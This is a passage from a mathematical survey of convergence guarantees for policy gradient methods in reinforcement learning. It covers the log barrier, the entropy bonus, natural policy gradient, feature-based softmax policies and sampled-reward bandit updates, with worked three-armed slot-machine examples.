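where the sum runs over all state-action pairs and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero, so the penalty has no upper limit. Apart from a constant, it equals λ times the average over states of KL(uniform‖π). The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)) is a standard measure of how much a distribution q differs from p.

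The derivative of the new objective is

∂L/∂θ(s,a) = d(s) π(a|s) A(s,a)/(1 − γ) + λ/|S| · (1/|A| − π(a|s))

For a rare action, the first term almost vanishes, but the second stays close to λ/(|S||A|), so the action's logit keeps rising at a steady rate.

When the policy chooses the three slot machines that pay 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 with probabilities 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, plain ascent raises the second arm's logit more than six times as fast as the best arm's. With a log barrier of λ = 0.01, the best arm's logit rises by 0.0043 per unit of step size and the second arm's by only 0.0004. With a step size of 0.4, the best arm overtakes the second after about 800 steps in a small-step approximation, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 for plain ascent.

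Theorem 5.2 of Agarwal and colleagues turns this into a guarantee. If the gradient of L has length at most λ/(2|S||A|), then for every start distribution ρ

V*(ρ) − V(ρ) ≤ 2λD/(1 − γ)

where D is the distribution mismatch coefficient. The proof considers any action a with a positive advantage in some state s. The first term of its derivative is then positive, so the second term alone cannot exceed the length of the gradient:

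λ/|S| · (1/|A| − π(a|s)) ≤ λ/(2|S||A|)

Rearranging gives π(a|s) ≥ 1/(2|A|), so a nearly stationary policy cannot give very low probability to an action that is better than the policy's average. On a softmax plateau, the policy does give such an action very low probability.

With this lower bound on π(a|s), a small derivative does imply a small advantage. Solving the derivative formula for A(s,a) gives

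A(s,a) = (1 − γ)/d(s) · [ (1/π(a|s)) · ∂L/∂θ(s,a) + λ/|S| · (1 − 1/(π(a|s)|A|)) ]

The first term in the bracket is at most 2|A| · λ/(2|S||A|) = λ/|S|, and the second is also at most λ/|S|. Since d(s) ≥ (1 − γ)μ(s), the advantage is at most 2λ/(μ(s)|S|). We then use the performance difference lemma to sum these advantages, weighting each by the optimal policy's visitation d*(s). The sum of d*(s)/μ(s) over states is at most |S|D, which gives the theorem.

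For the three arms at λ = 0.01, the theorem guarantees a loss of at most 0.02. L has a single stationary policy there, which chooses the best arm 96.4% of the time and loses about 0.0065.

To come within ε of the optimum, we set λ = ε(1 − γ)/(2D). The usual smoothness argument then gives the number of steps until the gradient is short enough. Corollary 5.1 states that the best policy found in T steps is within ε of the optimum if

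T ≥ 320 |S|²|A|² D² / ((1 − γ)⁶ ε²)

This bound has the same form as the one for projected gradient ascent, with an extra factor of about 5|S||A|. It is polynomial in every quantity and contains no hidden constant such as c, the lowest probability of an optimal action during the run. So with the log barrier, gradient ascent needs only polynomially many steps on the ladder where plain softmax ascent takes more than exponential time.

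The corollary allows any initial logits, but its proof assumes that the gap between the initial value of L and its maximum is at most 1/(1 − γ). This bound is guaranteed only if the initial policy is uniform. For any other initial policy, the penalty adds to the gap, but λ is so small that the increase is negligible unless the logits are enormous.

### The entropy bonus

Practitioners more often add entropy. The objective becomes

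Ṽ(μ) = V(μ) + τ · E[Σₜ γᵗ (−log π(aₜ|sₜ))]

where τ > 0 is called the temperature. In each state, the expected value of −log π is the policy's entropy, which is zero for a deterministic policy and log|A| for a uniform one. A policy that abandons an action altogether thus gives up only a limited bonus, whereas the log barrier would impose an infinite penalty.

For slot machines, the derivative with respect to an arm's logit is

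π(a) · (r(a) − τ log π(a) − Ṽ)

The entropy bonus adds −τ log π(a) to the arm's reward, but the gradient for the arm's logit is still multiplied by π(a). Suppose that, of three arms, the policy chooses one almost always and another with a probability of one in a million. With λ = τ = 0.01, the barrier raises the rare arm's logit by about 0.0033 per unit of step size, and the entropy bonus raises it by about 0.00000014. At the probabilities 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, the second arm's logit still rises about four times as fast as the best arm's under an entropy bonus with τ = 0.01.

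Agarwal and colleagues left open whether ascent with an entropy bonus has a polynomial rate. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves a linear (geometric) rate towards the maximum of Ṽ. With slot machines, the policy that attains this maximum is softmax(r/τ), which has logits r(a)/τ. The proof tracks the vector ζ = τθ − r after subtracting its mean, which is zero at that policy. Each step of size η multiplies ζ by the matrix

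I − τη (diag(π) − ππᵀ)

On vectors whose entries sum to zero, the smallest eigenvalue of diag(π) − ππᵀ is at least the smallest action probability. If τη ≤ 1, each step therefore multiplies the norm of ζ by at most 1 − τη · minₐ π(a). The distance in Ṽ depends on the square of this norm, so it shrinks at twice the rate.

The smallest probability stays above some positive constant throughout the run, because no action's probability vanishes at the regularised optimum. But this constant is at most the worst arm's probability at that optimum. The table shows the consequences for the three arms, and its last column gives the shortest halving time that the theorem could guarantee at the largest permitted step size, 1/τ.

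| τ | Reward lost at the regularised optimum | Probability of the worst arm there | Steps to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.18 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.027 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3,800 |
| 0.01 | 0.000005 | 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 4 × 10³⁸ |

At a high temperature, the policy converges quickly, but to a limit that loses a lot of reward. Lowering the temperature brings the limit closer to the optimum, but the guaranteed rate becomes so slow that it is almost meaningless. The guarantee is pessimistic near the optimum because the worst arm's logit settles slowest, and its exact value hardly affects the reward once that arm is rarely chosen.

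The general theorem has the same weakness. If μ covers every state, the distance in Ṽ after t steps is at most a constant times e^(−C(t−1)). Liu and colleagues write out the exponent of the earlier result as

C = (1 − γ) τ η μ_min κ² / (|S| D)

where μ_min is the smallest start probability, D refers to the regularised optimum, and κ is the lowest probability of any action in any state during the run. Their own analysis removes |S| and D but keeps κ². It also allows larger step sizes, though not all of them. Plain softmax ascent converges for any constant step size, but with the entropy bonus it failed to converge at a large step size in their test on a random MDP.

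### How much of the open question remains

The paper describes its linear rate as resolving the question of Agarwal and colleagues, but it does so only for the rate in t at a fixed temperature. Agarwal and colleagues asked for a bound polynomial in |S|, |A|, 1/(1 − γ), 1/ε and D, and conjectured that none may exist.

Getting close to the original optimum requires a low temperature τ. The entropy bonus totals at most τ log|A|/(1 − γ), so the value of the regularised optimal policy is within that amount of the original optimum. With γ = 0.99 and four actions, keeping this bound below 0.1 requires τ ≈ 0.0007. If an action's regularised advantage, without its own entropy term, is −1, its probability at the regularised optimum is e^(−1/τ), or about 10⁻⁶⁰². The exponent C contains the square of a number no larger than this, so the bound on the number of steps is exponential in 1/ε. The theorem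 therefore doesn't establish a polynomial rate, but it doesn't show that the method is slow either.

The paper's linear rate and the 1/t lower bound for plain ascent describe convergence to different optima, so its conclusion from these rates that entropy speeds up optimisation needs care.

One way to remove the bias is to use the bonus only at the start. For slot machines, softmax(r/τ) makes the best arm the most likely one at every temperature. With τ = 1, it chooses the three arms with probabilities 0.43, 0.39 and 0.18. If we then switch off the bonus, the best arm's probability never falls, and plain ascent has an error of at most about 27/t. The theorem for this two-stage method limits the first stage to a multiple of e^(1/τ) · log((τ + 1)/Δ) steps, where Δ is the difference between the two best rewards. Since Δ is usually unknown, the paper suggests switching once the policy has almost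 stopped changing.

Another way is to lower the temperature in proportion to 1/log t. The paper conjectures that this can converge faster than 1/t, and its simulations support this, but the proof is incomplete because the smallest action probability then tends to zero. Both results concern a single state, and the paper leaves decaying entropy in general MDPs as an open problem.

### The natural policy gradient

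The natural policy gradient (NPG), which Kakade introduced in 2001, measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy instead of how much it changes the parameters. It uses the Fisher information matrix

F = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s)ᵀ

and the update

θ_new = θ + η F†∇V(ρ)

where F† is the pseudoinverse of F. An ordinary inverse does not exist, because adding the same number to all logits in a state leaves the policy unchanged.

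For a tabular softmax policy, the update has a simple form. If w is a vector of logit changes, the entry of Fw for state s and action a is

d(s) π(a|s) · (w(s,a) − Σ_b π(b|s) w(s,b))

We need a w for which this equals the gradient, d(s)π(a|s)A(s,a)/(1 − γ). The choice w = A/(1 − γ) works, because the advantages in each state average to zero under the policy. The factors d(s) and π(a|s) appear on both sides and cancel. Up to a constant in each state, the update is therefore

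θ_new(s,a) = θ(s,a) + η A(s,a)/(1 − γ)

π_new(a|s) = π(a|s) · exp(η A(s,a)/(1 − γ)) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the multiplicative weights rule, a classical method in online learning. The derivation needs only that the policy can reach each state, however rarely it does so.

Here is one step of size 1 on the three arms, for plain softmax ascent and for NPG.

| Arm | Advantage | Probability before | After a plain step | After an NPG step |
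|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +0.107 | 1% | 0.994% | 1.11% |
| Second | +0.007 | 98% | 98.020% | 98.44% |
| Worst | −0.793 | 1% | 0.986% | 0.45% |

The second arm still becomes more likely under NPG, but the best arm's probability grows faster. Each step multiplies the ratio of the best arm's probability to the second arm's by e^0.1, or about 1.105, and the best arm overtakes the second after 46 steps. With a step size of 0.4, this takes 115 steps.

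### Why the number of states drops out

Theorem 5.3 of Agarwal and colleagues states that NPG, started from the uniform policy with rewards between 0 and 1, satisfies

V*(ρ) − V⁽ᵀ⁾(ρ) ≤ log|A|/(ηT) + 1/((1 − γ)²T)

for any step size η > 0. If η ≥ (1 − γ)² log|A|, the policy is within ε of the optimum after at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps. The bound does not depend on the number of states, the number of actions or the mismatch coefficient. It also holds for the last policy, not just the best one found.

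The proof begins by rewriting the update as

A(s,a) = (1 − γ)/η · [log(π_new(a|s)/π(a|s)) + log Z(s)]

Since the advantages average to zero, Jensen's inequality gives log Z(s) ≥ 0. Inserting the formula for A into the performance difference lemma shows that, for any start distribution ν,

V_new(ν) − V(ν) = (1/η) · E[KL(π_new‖π) + log Z(s)] ≥ (1 − γ)/η · E_ν[log Z(s)]

The first expectation is over the states the new policy visits starting from ν, and it gives each state s a weight of at least (1 − γ)ν(s). Therefore no state's value falls, and a large log Z guarantees a large improvement.

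The same substitution with an optimal policy π* gives the remaining distance:

V*(ρ) − V(ρ) = (1/η) · E_{d*}[KL(π*‖π) − KL(π*‖π_new) + log Z(s)]

Here the states come from d*, the optimal policy's visitation distribution. When we sum over T steps, all the divergences cancel except the first and last. The first is at most log|A| if the initial policy is uniform, so it contributes at most log|A|/η. To bound the log Z terms, we apply the improvement inequality with ν = d*. Their sum, including the factor 1/η, is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the total improvement in V(d*), and that improvement cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). Dividing by T bounds the average gap to the optimal value. Since the values never fall, the last policy's gap is no larger than the average, which proves the theorem.

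No mismatch coefficient appears because the improvement inequality holds for any start distribution, including d*. Plain gradient ascent lacks such an inequality because the size of its update in a state depends on how often the current policy visits that state.

A bad initial policy also does much less harm than under softmax ascent. If each state has a single optimal action a*, log|A| becomes the average of −log π(a*|s) for the initial policy π. An initial probability of one in a million contributes 13.8 instead of a factor of a million or more.

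In the corridor of length 600, projected ascent needs more than 10⁷⁰ steps to leave the plateau, while NPG comes within 1 of the optimum in at most about 720,000 steps. However, this guarantee relies on knowing the exact advantages near the far end, where the initial policy almost never goes.

### Linear rates and policy mirror descent

Agarwal and colleagues note that 2009 and 2019 analyses of the same update imply slower rates than theirs. Later work found faster rates. Liu and colleagues prove that NPG converges linearly from the first step for any constant step size, meaning that their bound on the error is multiplied by a factor below 1 at each step. Until the policy is close to optimal, this factor depends on the probability of the highest-advantage actions and on the margin between them and the next-best action. If either is small, the factor is close to 1 and the 1/T bound is more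 useful. Even in the best case, the factor is no smaller than γ.

NPG can be much faster close to the optimum. Let h = η/(1 − γ) be the multiplier of the advantage in the exponent, and let Δ be the smallest loss from a single non-optimal action. Each step eventually multiplies the distance to the optimum by about e^(−hΔ), which is about 0.905 in the three-armed example with h = 1. Liu and colleagues credit the upper bound to earlier work and prove a matching lower bound for every MDP.

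We can also write the NPG update as an optimisation problem. In each state, the new action distribution is the p that maximises

h Σₐ p(a) Q(s,a) − KL(p‖π)

NPG is thus a form of policy mirror descent, with the KL divergence as the penalty for moving away from the current policy. As h grows, the penalty matters less and the algorithm approaches policy iteration. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, policy mirror descent has a 1/k error after k steps for any constant step size. Step sizes that grow geometrically give a linear rate, and suitable adaptive step sizes multiply the error by γ at each step.

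NPG also works well with an entropy bonus. In the form that Liu and colleagues use, each step multiplies the bound on the error in the regularised action values by

1 − (1 − γ) · ητ/(1 + ητ)

This factor does not include the smallest probability, but the rate for plain gradient ascent on the same objective does. The tiny constants in that rate therefore come from combining entropy with the ordinary softmax gradient, not from the regularised problem itself.

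### What the published bounds can and cannot rank

The upper bounds below are for getting within 0.1 of the optimum in a problem with 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.99 and a mismatch coefficient of 100. The bound for plain softmax ascent also assumes a uniform start distribution.

| Method | Upper bound on the number of steps |
|---|---|
| NPG | 2 × 10⁵ |
| Plain softmax ascent | 1.6 × 10²²/c² |
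| Projected ascent (Theorem 4.1) | 2.5 × 10²² |
| Softmax ascent with log barrier | 5 × 10²⁵ |

The bound for the log barrier is about 2.6 × 10²⁰ times the bound for NPG. The number of states, the number of actions and the mismatch coefficient together contribute a factor of 1.6 × 10⁹, and four extra powers of 1/(1 − γ) contribute 10⁸. The rest comes from one extra power of 1/ε and a larger constant.

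These numbers do not rank the algorithms because, as Li and colleagues caution, a better upper bound may only reflect a better proof. For example, if c is above about 0.02, plain softmax ascent has a better bound in the table than ascent with the log barrier, even though the barrier is meant to speed up ascent. The NPG bound is not tight either. With very large step sizes, NPG becomes policy iteration, whose standard bound here is fewer than 700 iterations, but Theorem 5.3 still gives about 100,000.

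The lower bound on the ladder shows that NPG is faster than plain softmax ascent, but the table contains no comparable evidence that NPG is faster than the log barrier.

### TRPO and PPO

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO, 2015), a widely used algorithm, builds on the same idea as NPG. It maximises the new policy's average advantage over the old one, subject to a limit on the average KL divergence between them. When the limit is small, the average advantage is approximately linear in the parameters and the divergence is approximately quadratic, with the Fisher matrix as its curvature. The solution is then approximately a step in the NPG direction, with its length set by the limit. Agarwal and colleagues therefore describe the TRPO and NPG updates as closely related for small steps.

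Proximal policy optimisation (PPO, 2017) takes several gradient steps on the same batch of data without using the Fisher matrix. In its usual form, it removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set percentage. Li and colleagues suggest that their comparison of NPG with softmax ascent helps explain why TRPO and PPO do better in practice.

The guarantee for NPG does not carry over to TRPO or PPO, however. It assumes a separate logit for every state-action pair and exact advantages in every state, including states the policy almost never visits. TRPO and PPO usually train a neural network whose parameters affect many states at once, and they estimate advantages from the states they visit. PPO also differs from NPG in its update. Its limit on policy change has no effect until the probabilities have moved, so the first gradient on each fresh batch is an ordinary policy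 gradient, including the factor π(a|s).

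## Softmax policies built on features: what is guaranteed when not every policy can be represented

The guarantees for the log barrier, the entropy bonus and the tabular natural gradient all rely on a separate logit for every state-action pair. Large problems need a formula that computes the logits from fewer numbers. The simplest is a log-linear policy, which describes each state-action pair by a vector φ(s,a) of d features and sets

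π(a|s) = exp(θ·φ(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(θ·φ(s,b))

The logit θ·φ(s,a) is a weighted sum of the features, and the d weights in θ are the only parameters. The tabular softmax policy is the special case in which every state-action pair has its own feature. With fewer features, changing one weight changes many logits.

### Three slot machines and one feature

Suppose three slot machines pay 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 on average, and each has a single feature, with values 1, −1 and 0 respectively. A softmax policy with one parameter θ then gives them logits θ, −θ and 0. The probability of choosing the best machine approaches 1 as θ goes to infinity, and the probability of choosing the second-best approaches 1 as θ goes to minus infinity.

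The derivative of the mean reward is the covariance between feature and reward under the policy. It has the same sign as

0.9e^θ + 0.2 − 0.8e^(−θ)

which is negative below θ ≈ −0.18 and positive above it. The mean reward is lowest there, at 0.664, and rises on both sides. From θ = −0.4, where the policy chooses the three arms with probabilities 21%, 47% and 32%, ascent moves towards the second-best arm and never returns. With separate logits, ascent from the same probabilities would eventually reach the best arm.

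Gradient ascent fails here because the features put the worst arm between the other two. If the second-best arm had feature value 0 and the worst had −1, a higher feature value would always mean a higher reward, so the covariance would be positive under every policy and ascent would succeed from every starting point.

This class is closed under policy improvement, at least in the limit, because it can approach the policy that always picks the best arm. It violates Bhandari and Russo's other condition because the one-period problem has a bad stationary point.

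### Fitting the action values

Agarwal and colleagues analyse a variant of the natural policy gradient for log-linear policies, which they call Q-NPG. Episodes begin with a state and an action drawn from a distribution ν, and the current policy chooses all later actions. Each step of the algorithm looks for the weights w, of length at most W, that minimise the average of

(Q(s,a) − w·φ(s,a))²

over the state-action pairs in these episodes, with later periods discounted. It then adds ηw to θ, which multiplies each π(a|s) by exp(ηw·φ(s,a)) and rescales. In the tabular case, w can be the full table of action values, and the step is an ordinary NPG step.

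Their Theorem 6.1 compares the result with any fixed policy π̃, called the comparator. If all feature vectors have length at most B and the first policy is uniform, the best policy found in T steps falls short of π̃, in expectation, by at most

BW/(1 − γ) · √(2 log|A|/T) + √(4|A| κ ε_stat/(1 − γ)³) + √(4|A| ε_bias)/(1 − γ)

The first term is the optimisation error, which vanishes as the number of steps grows.

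The second term is the estimation error. In practice the algorithm fits w to a finite sample, and ε_stat is the extra mean squared error this causes. With N samples per step, ε_stat falls at least as fast as 1/√N. The condition number κ measures how much a small error in w on the training data can matter in the states the comparator visits. It is the largest factor by which the mean square of a linear function of the features can grow when we move from ν to the comparator's states, with actions chosen uniformly.

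In the tabular case with uniform starting actions, κ equals the distribution mismatch coefficient D if the comparator is optimal. With few features, κ can be much smaller. Agarwal and colleagues show that some ν always gives κ ≤ d, and that finding it requires only the set of feature vectors, not the transition probabilities or the optimal policy. A problem with a million states and ten features therefore has a start distribution with κ at most 10, but the learner must still be able to begin episodes from that distribution.

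The third term does not shrink with more steps or more data. The transfer error ε_bias is the mean squared error of the best available w, measured on the comparator's states instead of the current policy's. A fit that is accurate on the states the current policy visits can be poor on those the comparator visits. The transfer error is zero in the tabular case and in linear MDPs, where every policy's action values are linear in the features. In other cases, it can weaken the guarantee considerably. For example, with four actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 allows a shortfall of 4, while the largest possible value is 10.

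We can also bound the transfer error by the ordinary fitting error on the current policy's states, but this brings back a worst-case ratio. The bound multiplies the fitting error by the largest ratio of the comparator's state-action distribution to ν, divided by 1 − γ. For estimation error, the milder factor κ is enough because the difference between two fits is linear in the features.

### A guarantee against a comparator

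The proof adapts the one for tabular NPG, with the comparator in place of the optimal policy. Each step lowers the KL divergence from the comparator to the current policy, averaged over the comparator's states, by at least

η(1 − γ) · (current shortfall) − η · (fitting error) − η²B²W²/2

The total decrease is at most log|A|, so the shortfall cannot stay large unless the fitting error also stays large. Choosing η to balance the remaining terms gives the 1/√T rate. The faster 1/T rate for tabular NPG relies on every step improving every state, which an imperfect fit doesn't guarantee.

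This argument does not involve finding where the gradient of V is zero. The comparator need not be optimal or even belong to the policy class, and both κ and ε_bias depend on the choice of comparator. The theorem can therefore give a useful guarantee relative to a modest policy whose action values are easy to fit, but a useless one relative to the optimal policy. It also doesn't rule out bad local optima or show that plain gradient ascent would avoid them.

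In the one-feature example, if each episode lasts one period and ν chooses the arms uniformly, the least-squares weight is (1.0 − 0.9)/2 = 0.05. Every Q-NPG step therefore raises θ, and the policy approaches the best arm from any start. On the same problem, plain ascent fails to approach the best arm whenever it starts from θ below −0.18.

The standard natural gradient also fails from those starts. With one parameter, the Fisher matrix is a single positive number, so it can change the length of a step but not its direction. Q-NPG succeeds here because it fits all three arms equally well, no matter how rarely the current policy chooses them.

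Theorem 6.1 does not predict this success, because its bound is larger than the worst possible shortfall. The best fit has a mean squared error of about 0.6, so the bound's third term alone is about 2.7, and no policy can fall short by more than 0.9.

### Ranking matters more than accuracy

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, first presented in 2023, that approximation error is the wrong test for global convergence. They study multi-armed bandits with known rewards and note that, even in this setting, earlier work had found log-linear policy classes with exponentially many suboptimal local maxima, so some condition on the features is necessary.

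The main examples have four arms with rewards 9, 8, 7 and 6, and differ only in which of the same four feature vectors is assigned to each arm. The approximation error in the table is the Euclidean distance between the reward vector and its best linear fit.

| Features of the arms paying 9, 8, 7 and 6 | Approximation error | Softmax ascent | NPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,−2), (−1,0), (0,1), (2,0) | 14.2 | Reaches 9 | Reaches 9 |
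| (0,−2), (0,1), (−1,0), (2,0) | 14.3 | Stuck at 8 | Reaches 9 |
| (−1,0), (0,−2), (0,1), (2,0) | 14.6 | Reaches 9 | Stuck at 8 |

The approximation errors are almost equal, and each is far larger than 3, the most any policy can lose. Yet the outcomes differ, including between the two algorithms, so approximation error alone isn't enough to predict whether either algorithm succeeds.

For NPG, Mei and colleagues prove an exact condition. Their version weights all arms equally in the regression, as Q-NPG did above. Let r̂ be the least-squares fit to the rewards. Each step adds ηr̂(a) to the logit of arm a, so it multiplies the ratio of the best arm's probability to that of arm a by

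exp(η(r̂(best) − r̂(a)))

NPG therefore reaches the optimum from every start if and only if the best arm has strictly the highest fitted value. The fitted values can otherwise be in any order and very inaccurate. In the first row of the table they are 4.4, −0.8, −2.2 and 1.6, so the best arm has the highest value and NPG reaches the optimum. In the third row they are −0.6, 3.6, −1.8 and 1.2, so NPG moves to the second-best arm.

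Convergence is geometric when the condition holds. If two arms tie for the highest fitted value, the ratio of their probabilities never changes, as Mei and colleagues confirmed in a simulation.

The relevant property for softmax ascent is whether the features allow a vector w whose scores w·φ(a) put all the arms in the same order as their rewards. In the first row, w = (−1,−1) gives scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2. In the third row, w = (−3,−1) gives 3, 2, −1 and −6.

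No such w exists for the second row. Ranking the best arm above the second requires the second entry of w to be negative, and ranking the third arm above the fourth requires the first entry to be negative. The second arm then has a negative score and the third a positive one, so they are in the wrong order.

Suppose some weight vector w gives the arms scores that rank them in the same order as their rewards. The slope of the mean reward in the direction w is the covariance between these scores and the rewards. Because the scores and rewards have the same ranking, this covariance is positive under every policy with finite logits, as in the one-feature example. The gradient is therefore never zero, and ascent can only approach a policy that always chooses one arm. It remains to show that this is the best arm.

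Finding a suitable w is a linear programming problem, so a computer can check the condition quickly, but only if the ranking of the rewards is known. A given run can succeed even when the condition fails. In an example with six arms and two features, no w reproduces the ranking, but softmax ascent reached the optimum from the starting point that Mei and colleagues tried. In the same example, NPG reached the optimal plateau and then moved to a worse one.

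A method that reaches the optimum can still take many steps to get there. In the first row of the table, Mei and colleagues started both methods with about 98% of the probability on the worst arm. With the same step size, NPG reached the optimum in 85 steps and softmax ascent in 8.5 million. During softmax ascent, the expected reward plateaued near 7 and again near 8.

### Why the right ranking is not enough

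With two or more features, ascent can fail even when the features reproduce the ranking. Mei and colleagues added a second condition to their theorem, non-domination, which requires φ(i)·φ(i) > φ(i)·φ(j) for every pair of different arms i and j. They later found a counterexample to the theorem, according to *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025).

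A small problem shows what goes wrong. The starting parameters are θ = (−1, 0).

| Arm | Features | Reward | Initial probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | (3, 4) | 7 | 0.2% |
| Second | (−3, 4) | 1 | 95.0% |
| Worst | (0, 5) | 0 | 4.7% |

The weights (1,−4) give scores of −13, −19 and −20, which are the rewards minus 20. Subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the gradient, so the features fit the rewards perfectly for this purpose. Non-domination also holds, because all three feature vectors have length 5 and point in different directions.

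From this start, ascent mainly shifts probability from the worst arm to the second. To do so it moves θ in the direction of the difference between their features, (−3,−1). But this also lowers the best arm's logit relative to the worst arm's, because

(−3,−1) · (3,−1) = −8

where (3,−1) is the best arm's features minus the worst arm's. Solving the equations for small steps, we find that the worst arm's probability eventually falls in proportion to 1/t and the best arm's in proportion to 1/t^1.8. The best arm disappears faster than the worst, and the mean reward approaches 1 from below.

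With separate logits, the worst arm would become far rarer than the best, which is what lets ascent escape from the second arm.

Lin and colleagues therefore replace non-domination with a condition on these inner products. For three arms, numbered from best to worst, it is

(φ(2) − φ(3)) · (φ(1) − φ(3)) > 0

A step that favours the second arm over the worst must also favour the best arm over the worst. If the features also reproduce the ranking and all rewards are different, ascent with a small enough constant step size reaches the optimum from every start.

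The proof follows the earlier argument for three slot machines. In that argument, separate logits guaranteed that if the policy approached the second arm, the ratio of the best arm's probability to the worst arm's would grow without bound. Here, the new condition guarantees this.

For more arms, the condition covers every arm i and every pair of arms j and k that both pay less than i:

(φ(i) − φ(j)) · (φ(best) − φ(k)) ≥ 0

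The inequality must be strict if i is the best arm or if j and k are the same arm. Tabular features satisfy all of these inequalities, so the theorem includes the earlier result for separate logits.

The first row of the four-arm table also satisfies these conditions, which proves that ascent succeeds from every start. The third row violates them, because taking i as the best arm, j as the second and k as the third gives an inner product of −1. Ascent still succeeded on that row in the simulation, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

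Lin and colleagues also give two three-armed problems in which the rewards are exactly linear in the features. The first has features (8,0), (4,2) and (2,0) and rewards 12, 8 and 3, and ascent always succeeds. The second has features (8,0), (2,5) and (2,1) and rewards 12, 8 and 4. Its inner product is −4, and ascent fails from some starts at any constant step size. Agarwal and colleagues had left open whether exactly linear rewards are enough for softmax ascent to succeed, and the second problem shows that they are not.

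### Many states and continuous actions

All the ordering results concern a single state. With many states, the action values change with the policy, so their ranking can change too, and a condition on one fixed ranking cannot be applied unmodified. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* notes that it is unclear how to apply the ordering conditions to many states. The paper proves convergence for log-linear policies in general MDPs under two other assumptions, with an added entropy bonus.

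The first assumption is that under every policy the regularised action values are linear in the features, apart from a term that depends only on the state. For each policy π_θ there is then a weight vector θ̂ whose logits equal the policy's own regularised action values divided by the temperature τ, up to that term. In the reward convention used here, the gradient becomes

τ/(1 − γ) · F · (θ̂ − θ)

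where F is the Fisher matrix. If F has no zero eigenvalue, the gradient vanishes only at θ = θ̂, where the policy is the softmax of its own action values and hence optimal for the regularised objective. The distance to the optimum is at most a multiple of ‖θ̂ − θ‖², so the objective is gradient dominated as long as the smallest eigenvalue of F stays away from zero.

That eigenvalue could still shrink towards zero as the parameters grow. The second assumption prevents this by requiring that the features be continuous in the action and that no non-trivial weighted sum of them reach its maximum on a set of actions with positive probability under a fixed reference distribution. The entropy bonus penalizes the KL divergence between the policy and this reference distribution, and under the assumption the penalty grows without limit as the parameters do. Since ascent never lowers the objective,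 the parameters must stay in a bounded region, and convergence is geometric.

Sine and cosine features on an interval of actions can satisfy both assumptions in a suitable MDP, but piecewise-linear "hat" functions can violate the second. In the paper's example, one weighted sum of four hat functions equals its maximum throughout the middle third of the interval. As this sum is scaled up, the policy approaches the uniform distribution on that third, and the penalty levels off at log 3 (about 1.1).

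A finite set of actions always violates the second assumption, because the best-scoring action has positive probability by itself. The 2026 theorem therefore doesn't cover multi-armed bandits or tabular policies. It hardly overlaps with the work of Lin and colleagues, whose result doesn't require linear action values but applies only to a single state with finitely many actions. The 2026 theorem allows many states, provided that the actions are continuous and their values are exactly linear.

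Like the tabular result for the entropy bonus, the 2026 theorem assumes exact gradients and gives a rate of convergence to the regularised optimum, with a constant that depends on the starting parameters. It also assumes infinitely small steps.

### Neural policies

A neural policy replaces the weighted sum θ·φ(s,a) with a neural network's output f_θ(s,a). Agarwal and colleagues extend their comparator guarantee to such policies in Theorem 6.2. Here the natural gradient step fits the advantages with a linear function of ∇log π(a|s), which equals ∇f_θ(s,a) minus its average over the policy's actions. The gradient ∇f_θ(s,a) therefore replaces the feature vector φ(s,a), but it changes whenever the parameters do.

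If log π is β-smooth in the parameters and the first policy is uniform, the expected shortfall of the best policy from the comparator is at most

W/(1 − γ) · √(2β log|A|/T) + √(κ ε_stat/(1 − γ)³) + √ε_bias/(1 − γ)

The factor |A| disappears from the last two terms because this version fits the advantages directly and measures the transfer error on the comparator's own actions.

The assumptions are much harder to verify for a neural network than for fixed features. The condition number must stay bounded throughout training, and no start distribution chosen in advance ensures this, because the features keep changing. The transfer error must also be small at every step, which depends on how well the network's gradients can represent each new advantage function. Finally, a single smoothness constant β may not hold for all parameter values, because in a network with several layers, the curvature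 with respect to one layer's weights usually grows with the size of the next layer's weights.

Theorem 6.2 also covers only the natural gradient, so it doesn't show that plain gradient ascent on a neural policy avoids bad local optima. Lin and colleagues say that extending their ordering conditions to general MDPs and to nonlinear policies remains open.

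## Learning from sampled rewards: the method that is fastest with exact gradients can settle on the wrong action

Most of the guarantees so far assume exact gradients. A learner that doesn't know the rewards has to estimate the gradient from the actions it tries. It usually chooses those actions with the policy it is training, so a bad policy also produces bad data. This can reverse the ranking of softmax ascent and the natural policy gradient (NPG), even with only two slot machines.

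Suppose the better arm always pays 1 and the worse arm always pays 0.9. With exact gradients, NPG approaches the better arm at a geometric rate, while the error of softmax ascent shrinks only as 1/t.

### Updating from a single pull

Now the learner pulls one arm per step, choosing arm a with probability π(a), and sees only that arm's reward. It can still form an unbiased estimate of all the rewards, meaning one that is correct on average. The estimate is r(a)/π(a) for the arm it pulled and zero for every other arm. Dividing by π(a) compensates for how seldom the learner pulls a rare arm. With this estimate in place of the true rewards, the two updates become:

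- **Sampled softmax ascent** raises the logit of the pulled arm a by η(1 − π(a))r(a) and lowers the logit of every other arm b by ηπ(b)r(a).
- **Sampled NPG** raises the logit of the pulled arm by ηr(a)/π(a) and leaves the others alone.

Each sampled update, averaged over the possible pulls, equals the exact update. But because all rewards are positive, a single pull of the worse arm makes that arm more likely under both methods, though by different amounts.

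### A finite sum and an infinite one

Suppose the learner happens to pull the worse arm many times in a row, and let uₜ be the probability of the better arm after t such pulls. The chance that the learner never tries the better arm is the infinite product

(1 − u₀)(1 − u₁)(1 − u₂) …

This product is positive if the sum u₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … is finite, and zero if the sum is infinite.

Under NPG, each pull of the worse arm raises its logit by at least 0.9η, because π(a) is at most 1. If the logits start equal, uₜ is at most e^(−0.9ηt). These bounds form a geometric series with a finite sum, so the learner may never try the better arm.

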